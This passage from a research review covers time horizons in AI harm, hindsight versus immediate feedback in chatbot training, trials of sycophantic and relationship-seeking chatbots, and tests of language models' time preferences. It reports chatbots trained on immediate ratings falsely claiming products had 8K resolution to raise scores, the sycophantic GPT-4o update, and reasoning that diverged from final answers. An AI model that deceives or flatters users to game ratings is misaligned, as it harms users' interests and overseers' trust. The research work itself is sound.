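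Near and distant harms also differ in kind, since a worker who fears losing a job is thinking about their own income, whereas extinction would affect everyone. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave for 1,943 conclusions. Guests who disagreed about extinction or jobs differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures.

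In the debate about AI's effects on human relationships, a larger role was played by values and by definitions, such as whether a bond with a chatbot counts as real companionship. If a survey finds more concern about chatbots today than about extinction later, the difference may therefore reflect people's values about chatbots and their predictions about extinction. The evidence on values is weaker because speakers left about 42% of their value judgements unstated and the models had to infer them.

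People can also picture some harms more easily than others. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's death, while searches for "AI extinction" remained low. People have no similar news story about extinction to remember. A vivid account of a disaster fifty years away might therefore worry people more than a dry description of one next year.

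### Duration in scales of harm

Duration gets even less attention than delay in most of these surveys. Saeri and colleagues defined severity across ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but duration is not one of them. Some of their examples still imply a duration. "Authoritarian lock-in", an example of a catastrophic harm, implies a lasting one, whereas a loss of $100 billion could occur over a day or several years.

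Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, do give duration a score of its own. Their scale has three levels:

- 1 for a temporary harm from which people are likely to recover
- 2 for a harm lasting one to ten years, which may be reversible
- 3 for a harm that is permanent or lasts for generations

They treat the delay before a harm appears separately and call it "manifestation latency". The scores are their own judgements about types of harm, not survey answers. For instance, they describe environmental harm as long-term, and most financial or occupational harm as short to medium-term.

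The numbers 1, 2 and 3 rank durations but do not measure how much worse one is than another. If an analyst multiplied them by severity, a permanent harm would count 1.5 times as much as an equally severe harm lasting one year. If every bad year is equally bad, that ratio implies a discount rate of 200% a year. But a ten-year harm also scores 2, and comparing it with a permanent harm implies a rate of about 12%, so no single rate fits both comparisons. The definitions also combine duration with the chance of recovery, so a higher score could reflect either.

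Some researchers avoid numerical scores for this reason. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks harms only by order of severity, because people often give the same incident different scores. Such a ranking is enough to decide which of two harms is worse, but deciding whether a minor harm that is certain is better than a 10% chance of a severe one requires utilities. The paper's data come from a public database of AI incidents and controversies, which cannot include harms that have yet to appear.

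### A test that changes only the horizon

None of these surveys asked people to value the same AI outcome at different delays or durations. The question about extinction within 100 years came closest, but respondents gave a probability rather than a value. A direct test of utility independence would have to use gambles and keep the benefit and the harm the same.

For example, participants could advise a hospital in another city on whether to adopt an AI scheduling system. If the hospital does not adopt it, nothing changes. If it does, the system will either halve or double patients' waiting times for exactly one year, starting 1, 10 or 50 years from now, depending on the version. Because the hospital is in another city, participants think about other people's appointments in every version.

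To rule out doubt about the future, the instructions would have to tell participants to assume that one of the two outcomes is certain to happen and that nobody can prevent or repair it. Participants should also assume that the hospital will have the same number of patients, with the same needs, at every date, and that no better system will become available in the meantime.

The researcher then varies the probability p of the good outcome until the participant finds adopting the system exactly as good as not adopting it. Let B be the utility of the benefit, H the size of the harm and g(T) the discount factor at delay T, with no change worth zero. At the point of indifference,

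p · g(T) · B = (1 − p) · g(T) · H, so p = H / (B + H)

The discount factor cancels, so p should be the same at all three delays, however heavily the participant discounts. The table shows what three hypothetical participants would answer if the benefit were worth 100 and the harm 80.

| Discount rates | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for both | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 5% for the benefit, 2% for the harm | 45% | 52% | 77% |
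| 2% for the benefit, 5% for the harm | 44% | 37% | 16% |

The second and third participants violate utility independence, but the first, who also discounts, does not.

The interpretation of these answers depends on participants accepting that the harm is certain. Suppose the first participant believes there is a 50% chance that somebody will fix a problem that is fifty years away. They would then treat the harm as 40 instead of 80 and answer 29% at that delay. This would look like a violation even though their values had not changed, so the researcher should also ask participants how much they believed the instructions.

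A shift in the answers would count as a violation only if it were larger than ordinary inconsistency, since few of Bleichrodt and Johannesson's students gave identical answers. A survey can measure this inconsistency by asking each person the ten-year question twice, a week apart. Answers would then have to differ significantly more between 1 and 50 years than between the two identical questions. A violation might not show up in the average alone, because the shifts of participants like the second and third in the table would partly cancel each other out.

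If p stayed at 44%, that result would need checking too, because participants might have ignored the shared delay. The researcher could ask them to compare longer waits next year with longer waits in fifty years. If they care about delay in those comparisons but still give the same p in the gambles, the evidence for utility independence is much stronger. Some participants should also answer questions based on standard sequences, in case people distort probabilities more when the outcome is distant.

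Gambles with only benefits or only harms would help to explain a violation. Participants could choose between cutting waiting times by a quarter for certain and some chance of halving them, then make a similar choice between two harms. If their answers change with delay only when a gamble mixes benefits with harms, they are probably discounting the two at different rates. If their answers also change when all the outcomes are benefits, they are becoming more or less cautious as the outcomes get further away.

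Researchers also need to choose carefully when the outcome is announced. If participants are told today that waiting times will double in fifty years, they may count decades of worry as part of the harm. If nobody finds out until the year begins, the uncertainty lasts longer when the harm is fifty years away. Researchers can give each announcement time to half of the participants and check whether the ratings differ.

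To test duration instead of delay, the researcher would have every change in waiting times begin next year and last 1, 10 or 50 years. Under utility independence, p should again stay the same. In the standard gamble experiments on illness, however, the loss grew faster than the number of years affected. If lasting harms from AI follow the same pattern, people would demand a higher chance of success before adopting a system whose effects last 50 years.

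## Studies of ratings given at once and ratings given later

Developers can use ratings of a chatbot's answers to train it. The time horizon behind those ratings then affects how the chatbot treats everyone who uses it.

### How ratings become an objective

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The classic version has three steps:

1. The chatbot produces two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one.
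2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If three-quarters of raters prefer A, its score is about 1.1 higher than B's. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot to fit the raters' choices.

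Training can only use what the raters took into account. Suppose a student asks for help with an essay. Answer A is a finished essay, and answer B is a set of questions that help the student write one. A saves two hours tonight, but B leaves the student better prepared for an exam next year. If most raters prefer A because it saves time, training will push the chatbot towards writing essays, regardless of how the student does in the exam.

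Those raters may care about the exam as much as about tonight but not foresee the effect. Their ratings would match those of people who foresee it and don't care, so a short assessment window does not show that the raters discount the future.

The effects that raters miss can matter, because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

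### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when raters learn the consequences of an answer before they rate it. They start from the user's utility after the conversation:

U = Σ γ^t · r(s, a)

The sum runs from the end of the conversation, at time k, to time k + N, which is late enough for the consequences to have occurred. At each time t, s is the state of the world, a is the user's action, and r is how good that state and action are according to the user's preferences. The discount factor per period is γ.

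The foresight value of a conversation is the utility the user expects, given what they believe when it ends. The hindsight value is the expected utility calculated with a separate "world model", which predicts outcomes without relying on anything the chatbot told the user. Both definitions use the same preferences, discount factor and length N, so any gap between the two values comes from the difference between the user's beliefs and the world model's predictions, not from discounting.

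For example, say a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable television would have a utility of 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing. If it says that one of the televisions is 8K, and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. Training on foresight feedback therefore favours the false answer, while training on hindsight feedback favours the honest one.

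In practice, Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate what the user does next and how it turns out, then ask for a rating. The chatbot cannot raise its score by making the user too optimistic, because its claims do not affect the simulated outcome. However, mistakes in the simulation can still mislead the training. For example, if the simulation wrongly predicts that finished essays do no harm to exam results, ratings based on it will favour finished essays.

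### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products. Each product has a price and eight features, such as resolution. The chatbot can see the full list of prices and features, but the customer has to ask about them. The list sometimes leaves a feature unspecified, and in some cases the customer can see the prices. The customer then buys one of the products or none.

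Liang and colleagues measured the customer's utility as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the feature the customer needs
- for a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid

Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 gets a utility of 0.8.

On this scale, buying nothing is exactly as good as an even chance of the best purchase or a useless one. Liang and colleagues chose these numbers without asking customers about gambles. A customer who can easily return a product might place a useless purchase much closer to zero. The measure still shows whether people got what they needed, which their satisfaction at the end of the conversation may not show.

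During training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customers and the raters and predicted the outcomes. It compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models released in 2023 and 2024. Current chatbots are far more capable, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

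When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell and eventually became negative. In one example, the chatbot said two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated raters learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot, utility rose during training and became positive, and the chatbot correctly said no product had 8K resolution. Experiments using Llama-3-8B for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses gave similar results.

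The training also affected performance on other tasks. On a set of tests for false statements, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. Its rate of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users to please them) changed little, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 with immediate ratings and 0.667 with hindsight ratings.

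Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. The researchers gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

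| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned products) | 64% | 23% |

Users of the second chatbot were much better off, but a developer who looked only at first ratings would have had no reason to prefer it. First ratings were significantly correlated with utility among users of the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but not among users of the other one. This suggests that an immediate rating can be a reasonable guide to later utility until training teaches the chatbot to raise the rating by means other than increasing utility.

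The participants were shopping to someone else's requirements and learned the outcome within the same session, so these were not long-term effects in the usual sense. The requirements stayed the same and hardly any time passed, so the second rating differed from the first because the participants had learned the outcome. An evaluator with a discount rate of zero would have made the same mistake.

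### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

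OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had introduced a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after an answer. The update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had seemed beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

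The tests before release had a similar weakness. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively. None of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

This evidence comes from a widely used product, but it is weaker than an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The problem also became clear to OpenAI within two days of the full release, so a somewhat longer test might have caught it. Asking the same users a better question on the first day might also have caught it.

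OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released this update. That was evidently not enough when the reward signals favored sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and treat problems with a model's personality as a possible reason to block a release. It did not say over what period it would measure satisfaction. Trials lasting several weeks have also shown that satisfaction is not the same as a user's interests.

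### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to chatbots that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All the chatbots were versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers made them warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern, multiplied by a number between −1 and +1, to the model's internal activity. At +1 the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences, while at −1 it was cold and formal.

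After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between the two at any stage.

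Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind typically used for training, overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour, but the relationship-seeking versions were still rated higher in the final session. A developer who asked which kind of chatbot was more engaging after four weeks, rather than on the first day, would have made the same choice with less confidence.

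Other measurements gave more reason to doubt that decision. People who used relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Of all participants, 23% came to like their chatbot less but became more upset at parting from it. The researchers estimate that this pattern would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

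This attachment did not come with better health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the difference between the two kinds of chatbot was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Loneliness and social connection did not clearly differ either. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

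Discussing emotional and personal matters left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than discussing politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be a missed benefit rather than a harm, because compared with a group in a separate study who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotions were no worse off and those who discussed politics were better off. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so other differences between the groups could explain this result.

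### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the US. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A control group used no chatbot.

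Across sessions, people rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. Over the three weeks, though, its users were less satisfied with their conversations with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that conversations with friends and family seemed less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as friends and family did.

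The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. If the difference is real, it poses a harder problem than the shopping experiment does. Asking users to rate the sycophantic chatbot again after three weeks would not have revealed the loss, because they still rated it highly. Users could not have noticed the loss without knowing how satisfied they would have been after three weeks with the neutral chatbot. The researchers could detect it only by comparing randomly assigned groups.

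A rating given later is therefore not always hindsight feedback. The customer with the wrong television can check its resolution, but someone who has become slightly less satisfied with friends may not know that a chatbot is responsible.

### Asking again after people have acted

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, to collect later ratings in everyday life. After a chatbot conversation that could lead to a decision, for example about travel, the extension asks the user for a first rating. If it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation, it asks whether the user would now rate the conversation differently.

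Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and obtained second ratings for 71 of them. Trust changed significantly, mostly downwards. Participants said they revised their ratings because they had checked other sources or looked at their options again, not merely because time had passed.

The study is too small to establish how often people change their minds. The extension asked about six qualities, and the p-value for trust was 0.045. Even if nothing had changed, six independent tests would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. A booking confirmation also does not prove that someone followed the chatbot's advice. The participants' explanations are more useful than the statistics because they suggest that new information was the main reason for the changes.

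### Three reasons for a changed rating

When someone rates the same answer differently a year later, they may have learned something, come to want different things, or changed how much weight they give to different dates. Only the change in weight is evidence about discounting.

Suppose the student who received a finished essay values the time saved at 10 and, a year later, values the damage to that year's exam result at −12. The table shows three students who give the essay the same rating on the night they receive it and the same lower rating a year later.

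| Reason for the change | Rating on the night | Rating a year later |
|---|---|---|
| New information: the student first thought the damage had a 50% chance of happening | 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Changed preferences: the exam result first mattered half as much to the student | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Different weight on time: damage a year away first counted for half | 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

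A researcher cannot tell these students apart by their ratings alone. One way to distinguish them is to tell all three on the night that the damage is certain. The student who lacked information will then rate the essay −2, while the other two will still rate it 4. A year later, the researcher asks about another finished essay that will certainly damage an exam a year after that. The student whose preferences have changed will rate it −2, but the one who discounts will rate it 4, because the damage is again a year away.

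The student who discounts changes the rating only because the relative weight of the two dates has changed. On the night, the student counted time saved then twice as much as damage a year later, but looking back, the student counts both in full. With the original two-to-one ratio, the rating would still be positive. A consistent exponential discounter would therefore not give a lower rating after a year unless something else had changed.

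Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also treat the passage of time as a separate source of change, using the example of the preference reversal that hyperbolic discounting produces. Testing for this reversal with a chatbot would require ratings of the same known consequences at different delays, which the trials described here did not include.

### Choices that change within days

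Some changes are just noise, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including their number of child dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

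The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair of patients 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

The patients and the timing of the transplant had stayed the same, so new facts and discounting cannot easily explain the changes. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. For some of the least consistent people, models trained on their early choices also became worse at predicting their later ones.

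But Keswani and colleagues could not tell which changes reflected better judgement. Someone who considers fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what matters, or may be tired of answering questions. An AI system should probably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

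The kidney study limits what can be concluded when users change their rating of a chatbot after a month, because some of the change would have happened even without seeing any consequences. To measure this, researchers could ask some users for a second rating before any consequences have appeared, and compare their changes with those of users who have seen the results. The kidney study is only a rough guide to how large this effect would be, because its participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and most of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions.

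### The case for a longer window

Denton and colleagues call the focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They argue that developers should train and evaluate AI systems using evidence about how people fare over days, months and years in their thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. They think replacing raters with written principles would not be enough, because methods that do this still mostly judge individual answers. They want to find out when immediate benefits conflict with later ones and decide how to balance the two, without eliminating immediate benefits.

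The evidence above supports part of this argument, that immediate ratings can favour a chatbot that leaves people worse off and that training can widen the gap between ratings and outcomes. The strongest evidence comes from small models in an artificial shop. The trials in which people talked to chatbots for weeks found small or no effects on well-being, and none of these trials lasted long enough to show whether the effects grow, fade or stay the same over several years.

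A longer window also does not guarantee a better measure. Denton and colleagues describe how developers of recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media and similar platforms, moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value". They often measured this by whether people kept using the platform. Someone addicted to a platform also keeps using it, so this measure covers a longer period without necessarily reflecting the user's interests.

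### Slow and noisy evidence

Evidence about long-term effects arrives slowly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a year-long study of one version's users would have ended several versions later. Its results would still be useful if later versions behaved similarly, but they would have come too late to prevent harm from the version studied.

The signal is also weak compared with the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations. A trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 6,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Such a trial would take weeks or months to produce one comparison between two chatbots, whereas Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a chatbot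 for a single task.

Even a clear difference between two groups does not show which answers caused it. A user may have had hundreds of conversations, and may also have changed jobs or ended a relationship. Random assignment tends to balance those other events across the groups, so researchers can compare whole chatbots. But developers still cannot tell whether the harm came from too much praise, too little disagreement or something else, unless the groups' chatbots differ in only one respect.

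Simulated hindsight avoids the wait, but researchers have to know what to simulate. The shopping experiment could draw on a table of every product's true features, whereas no comparable data exist on how ten years of AI assistance affects a radiation planner's skill. Long trials would have to measure that effect first, and simulation could then apply the findings to many more conversations. Liang and colleagues expect that outcomes with complicated causes over a long period will need more elaborate simulations.

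### Who decides what is good for the user

A developer could be acting paternalistically by changing a chatbot that people enjoy but that may be bad for them. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those are real benefits, and an adult might reasonably accept slightly less satisfying conversations with friends in return.

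But these participants did not know about that downside when they chose. Telling them about it and letting them choose again would respect their judgement better than removing the option. This works less well when the downside affects someone else, such as the friends, or when the effect is so gradual that people cannot judge whether the warning applies to them. Denton and colleagues also note that standards of well-being vary between cultures. They want developers to state whose welfare they aim to improve, over what period and by which values.

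The user's later preferences are also an imperfect measure, because the chatbot may have shaped them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot increased people's desire for AI companionship. If a developer measured long-term success by that desire, training would reward the chatbot for creating attachment, even though the trial found no benefit to health. Hindsight simulation, as Liang and colleagues define it, prevents the chatbot from gaining by distorting the user's beliefs about outcomes, but it does not solve this problem because it treats the user's preferences as fixed.

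Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that developers should manage how AI systems influence preferences instead of trying to satisfy whatever preferences result. Among other conditions, they want people to endorse the changes on reflection and to be protected from manipulation. They point out that societies already shape preferences deliberately, for example through moral education and campaigns against smoking. But a chatbot may also influence that reflection. A user who has become attached to a companion chatbot may sincerely approve of the attachment, even if they would have rejected it a year earlier.

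Some outcomes, such as a student's unaided exam result or a doctor's accuracy in detecting tumours, are less vulnerable to this problem because a chatbot cannot improve them just by praising users or making them fond of it. Developers could give such measurements more weight than later satisfaction, at least where the system's purpose is clear. People disagree about the purpose of a companion chatbot, so someone has to decide whether a user who is happier with the chatbot and less interested in other people is better off.

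## Measurements of how language models weigh sooner against later

People ask language models whether to pay off a loan, change career or put off an operation, and the answers often trade something now against something later. Users rarely say how much weight later effects should get. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) warn in *EconEvals* that a model may then follow its own tendencies, whether or not they suit the user. Models also rate other models' answers during training, as the simulated shoppers did for Liang and colleagues. If the rating model gives little weight to later effects, the objective built from its ratings will too.

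A model's "time preference" here means a regular pattern in its choices, whatever produces it.

### From a choice to a yearly rate

Suppose a model picks $100 now over any sum below $128 in five years, and picks the later payment if it is above $128. If utility is proportional to money, the yearly discount rate r follows from this one indifference point:

100 × (1 + r)^5 = 128, so r = 1.28^(1/5) − 1 = 5.1%

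The same dollar difference implies very different annual discount rates at different delays. A model that is indifferent between $100 now and $101 later has a rate of 12.7% if the delay is a month, 1% if it is a year and 0.2% if it is five years. A small allowance for the trouble of waiting can therefore look like steep discounting when the delay is only a month.

### Sixteen models choosing for a user

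Fish and colleagues told models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They tried 240 combinations of sum and delay and asked about each twenty times, reversing the order of the options in half the repetitions. They then found the yearly rate that best fitted each model's choices. The table shows seven of the sixteen models, including those with the lowest and highest rates.

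| Model | Implied yearly rate | Consistency (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |

The other nine models had discount rates between 3.9% and 7.5%. Newer models were generally more consistent, but their rates were not always lower. The rate doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so a developer who switches to a newer version may change the rate without meaning to.

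Most of these rates look like ordinary interest rates, which makes them hard to interpret. A good adviser would tell a user who can earn 5% in a savings account to take $100 now over $104 in a year, however patient the user is. The models may be applying an interest rate common in finance textbooks, in which case we would learn little from these rates about how the models weigh a later illness or loss of skill.

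When the prompt specified an interest rate, the fifteen models tested this way chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. They can evidently apply a stated rate, at least to simple sums of money.

### What a hyperbolic curve implies

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve. GPT-4o's choices closely followed the hyperbolic curve, while the exponential one fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size, though the main analysis left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

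Mazeika and colleagues call this highly significant because it implies that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". But the shape of the curve does not show this. How much the future counts depends on k, which sets how steeply the discount factor falls at first:

| Delay | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 a year | Hyperbolic, k = 1 a year | Exponential, 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
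| 5 years | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 50 years | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A model with k = 1 gives a payment in five years about a fifth of the weight that the exponential discounter gives it. The model would give a payment more weight than the exponential discounter does only at delays longer than about 93 years, and the longest delay in the experiment was five years.

The good hyperbolic fit may even be a sign of steep discounting, because hyperbolic and exponential curves are almost identical over five years at low rates. If GPT-4o discounted at 6.7%, as Fish and colleagues estimated, a hyperbolic curve with the same value at five years would differ from the exponential one by at most about 0.01 before then. The exponential curve could hardly fit poorly while the hyperbolic one fitted well. GPT-4o therefore probably discounted more steeply in this experiment than in Fish and colleagues' experiment,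 although the two teams may have used different versions of it.

### Different questions, different rates

Other tests also give conflicting answers. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one days or months later. The choices are used to estimate a daily hyperbolic discount rate, k, which was 0.0016 for a Claude model, a Gemini model and Qwen3-8B, and 0.0025 for the smaller Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.013 for people.

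With these values, $100 today is worth as much as $230 in 100 days for a person, but only $116 to $125 for the models. By this measure, the models discount delayed money much less than people do. Even so, the $116 figure corresponds to a rate of about 72% a year, many times higher than any rate in *EconEvals*.

Closer testing did not confirm the models' apparent patience. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum in each question until the answer changed, Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, making it less patient than people. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the $31 was available immediately.

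*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found disorderly choices. For most of the models tested, the probability of choosing the later payment did not rise and fall with the size of the reward and the length of the wait as any normal discounting would predict.

These results seem to conflict with the high consistency scores in *EconEvals*. Fish and colleagues checked whether wording mattered by adding one of 36 names for the user to the prompt, and the rates hardly changed. But adding a name is a much smaller change than using different sums, delays and instructions.

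Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect an assessment window. They offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and most versions of the prompt stated a time horizon. With a horizon between one and five years, only the smaller payment arrives in time, and the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose it in 95% to 100% of cases. A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose it only about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. With a two-year horizon, its answer changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options.

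### Prompting a model to favour the future

The simplest way to correct a model's time preference is to tell it to behave differently. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve models, instructing them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The models then chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 in one-cent steps. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before they answer, changed their choices strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

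The one-cent steps are too coarse to reveal most changes in a model's discount rate. A model that is indifferent between 19 cents and 20 cents three weeks later has a rate of about 143% a year. Models with rates of 5% and 100% would therefore give the same answers, and an instruction that moved a model from one rate to the other would seem to have no effect.

Mazyaki and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. One DeepSeek model had waited for the 20 cents only once the earlier payment fell to 14 cents. Its explanation was that it had no personal preferences or use for money, and had modelled common human decision-making. That is plausible, since training text includes plenty of research on how people discount. But such explanations are weak evidence of why a model chose as it did. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found cases in which a model's written reasoning favoured taking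 the money today, but its final answer was to wait.

### Changing a model's internal activity

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed the choices of Qwen3-32B without changing the prompt. Kirk and colleagues used a similar technique to make chatbots warmer or colder. It has three steps:

1. The researchers took 400 questions with a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about planning a project, one answer concerned the next 30 days and the other the next 10 years.
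2. They recorded the model's internal activity for every answer, and subtracted the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones.
3. While the model answered new questions, they added a multiple of this difference to its activity to steer it towards the long term, or subtracted it to steer it towards the short term.

Each new question was a choice between a sum now and 1 to 100 times as much after a delay of one hour to ten years. The table shows the results for the strongest steering at one of the model's 64 layers.

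| Steering | Average multiple needed to wait | Share of answers choosing the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

These multiples are averages over twelve delays, so they do not correspond to a single yearly rate. Someone who discounted at a steady 5% a year would need an average multiple of 1.09 over the same delays. Without steering, Qwen3-32B was therefore much less patient than ordinary interest rates would justify, and only the version steered towards the long term came close.

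Adding a random pattern of the same size had smaller effects in no consistent direction, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. But the short-term and long-term answers also differed in urgency and abstraction, and the steering may have changed those too. Mráz and Shenk did not test whether a simple instruction would have worked as well. A separate test of travel planning measured planning ability rather than time preference. Moderate steering towards the long term made the itineraries more sensible, but the strongest steering made them worse.

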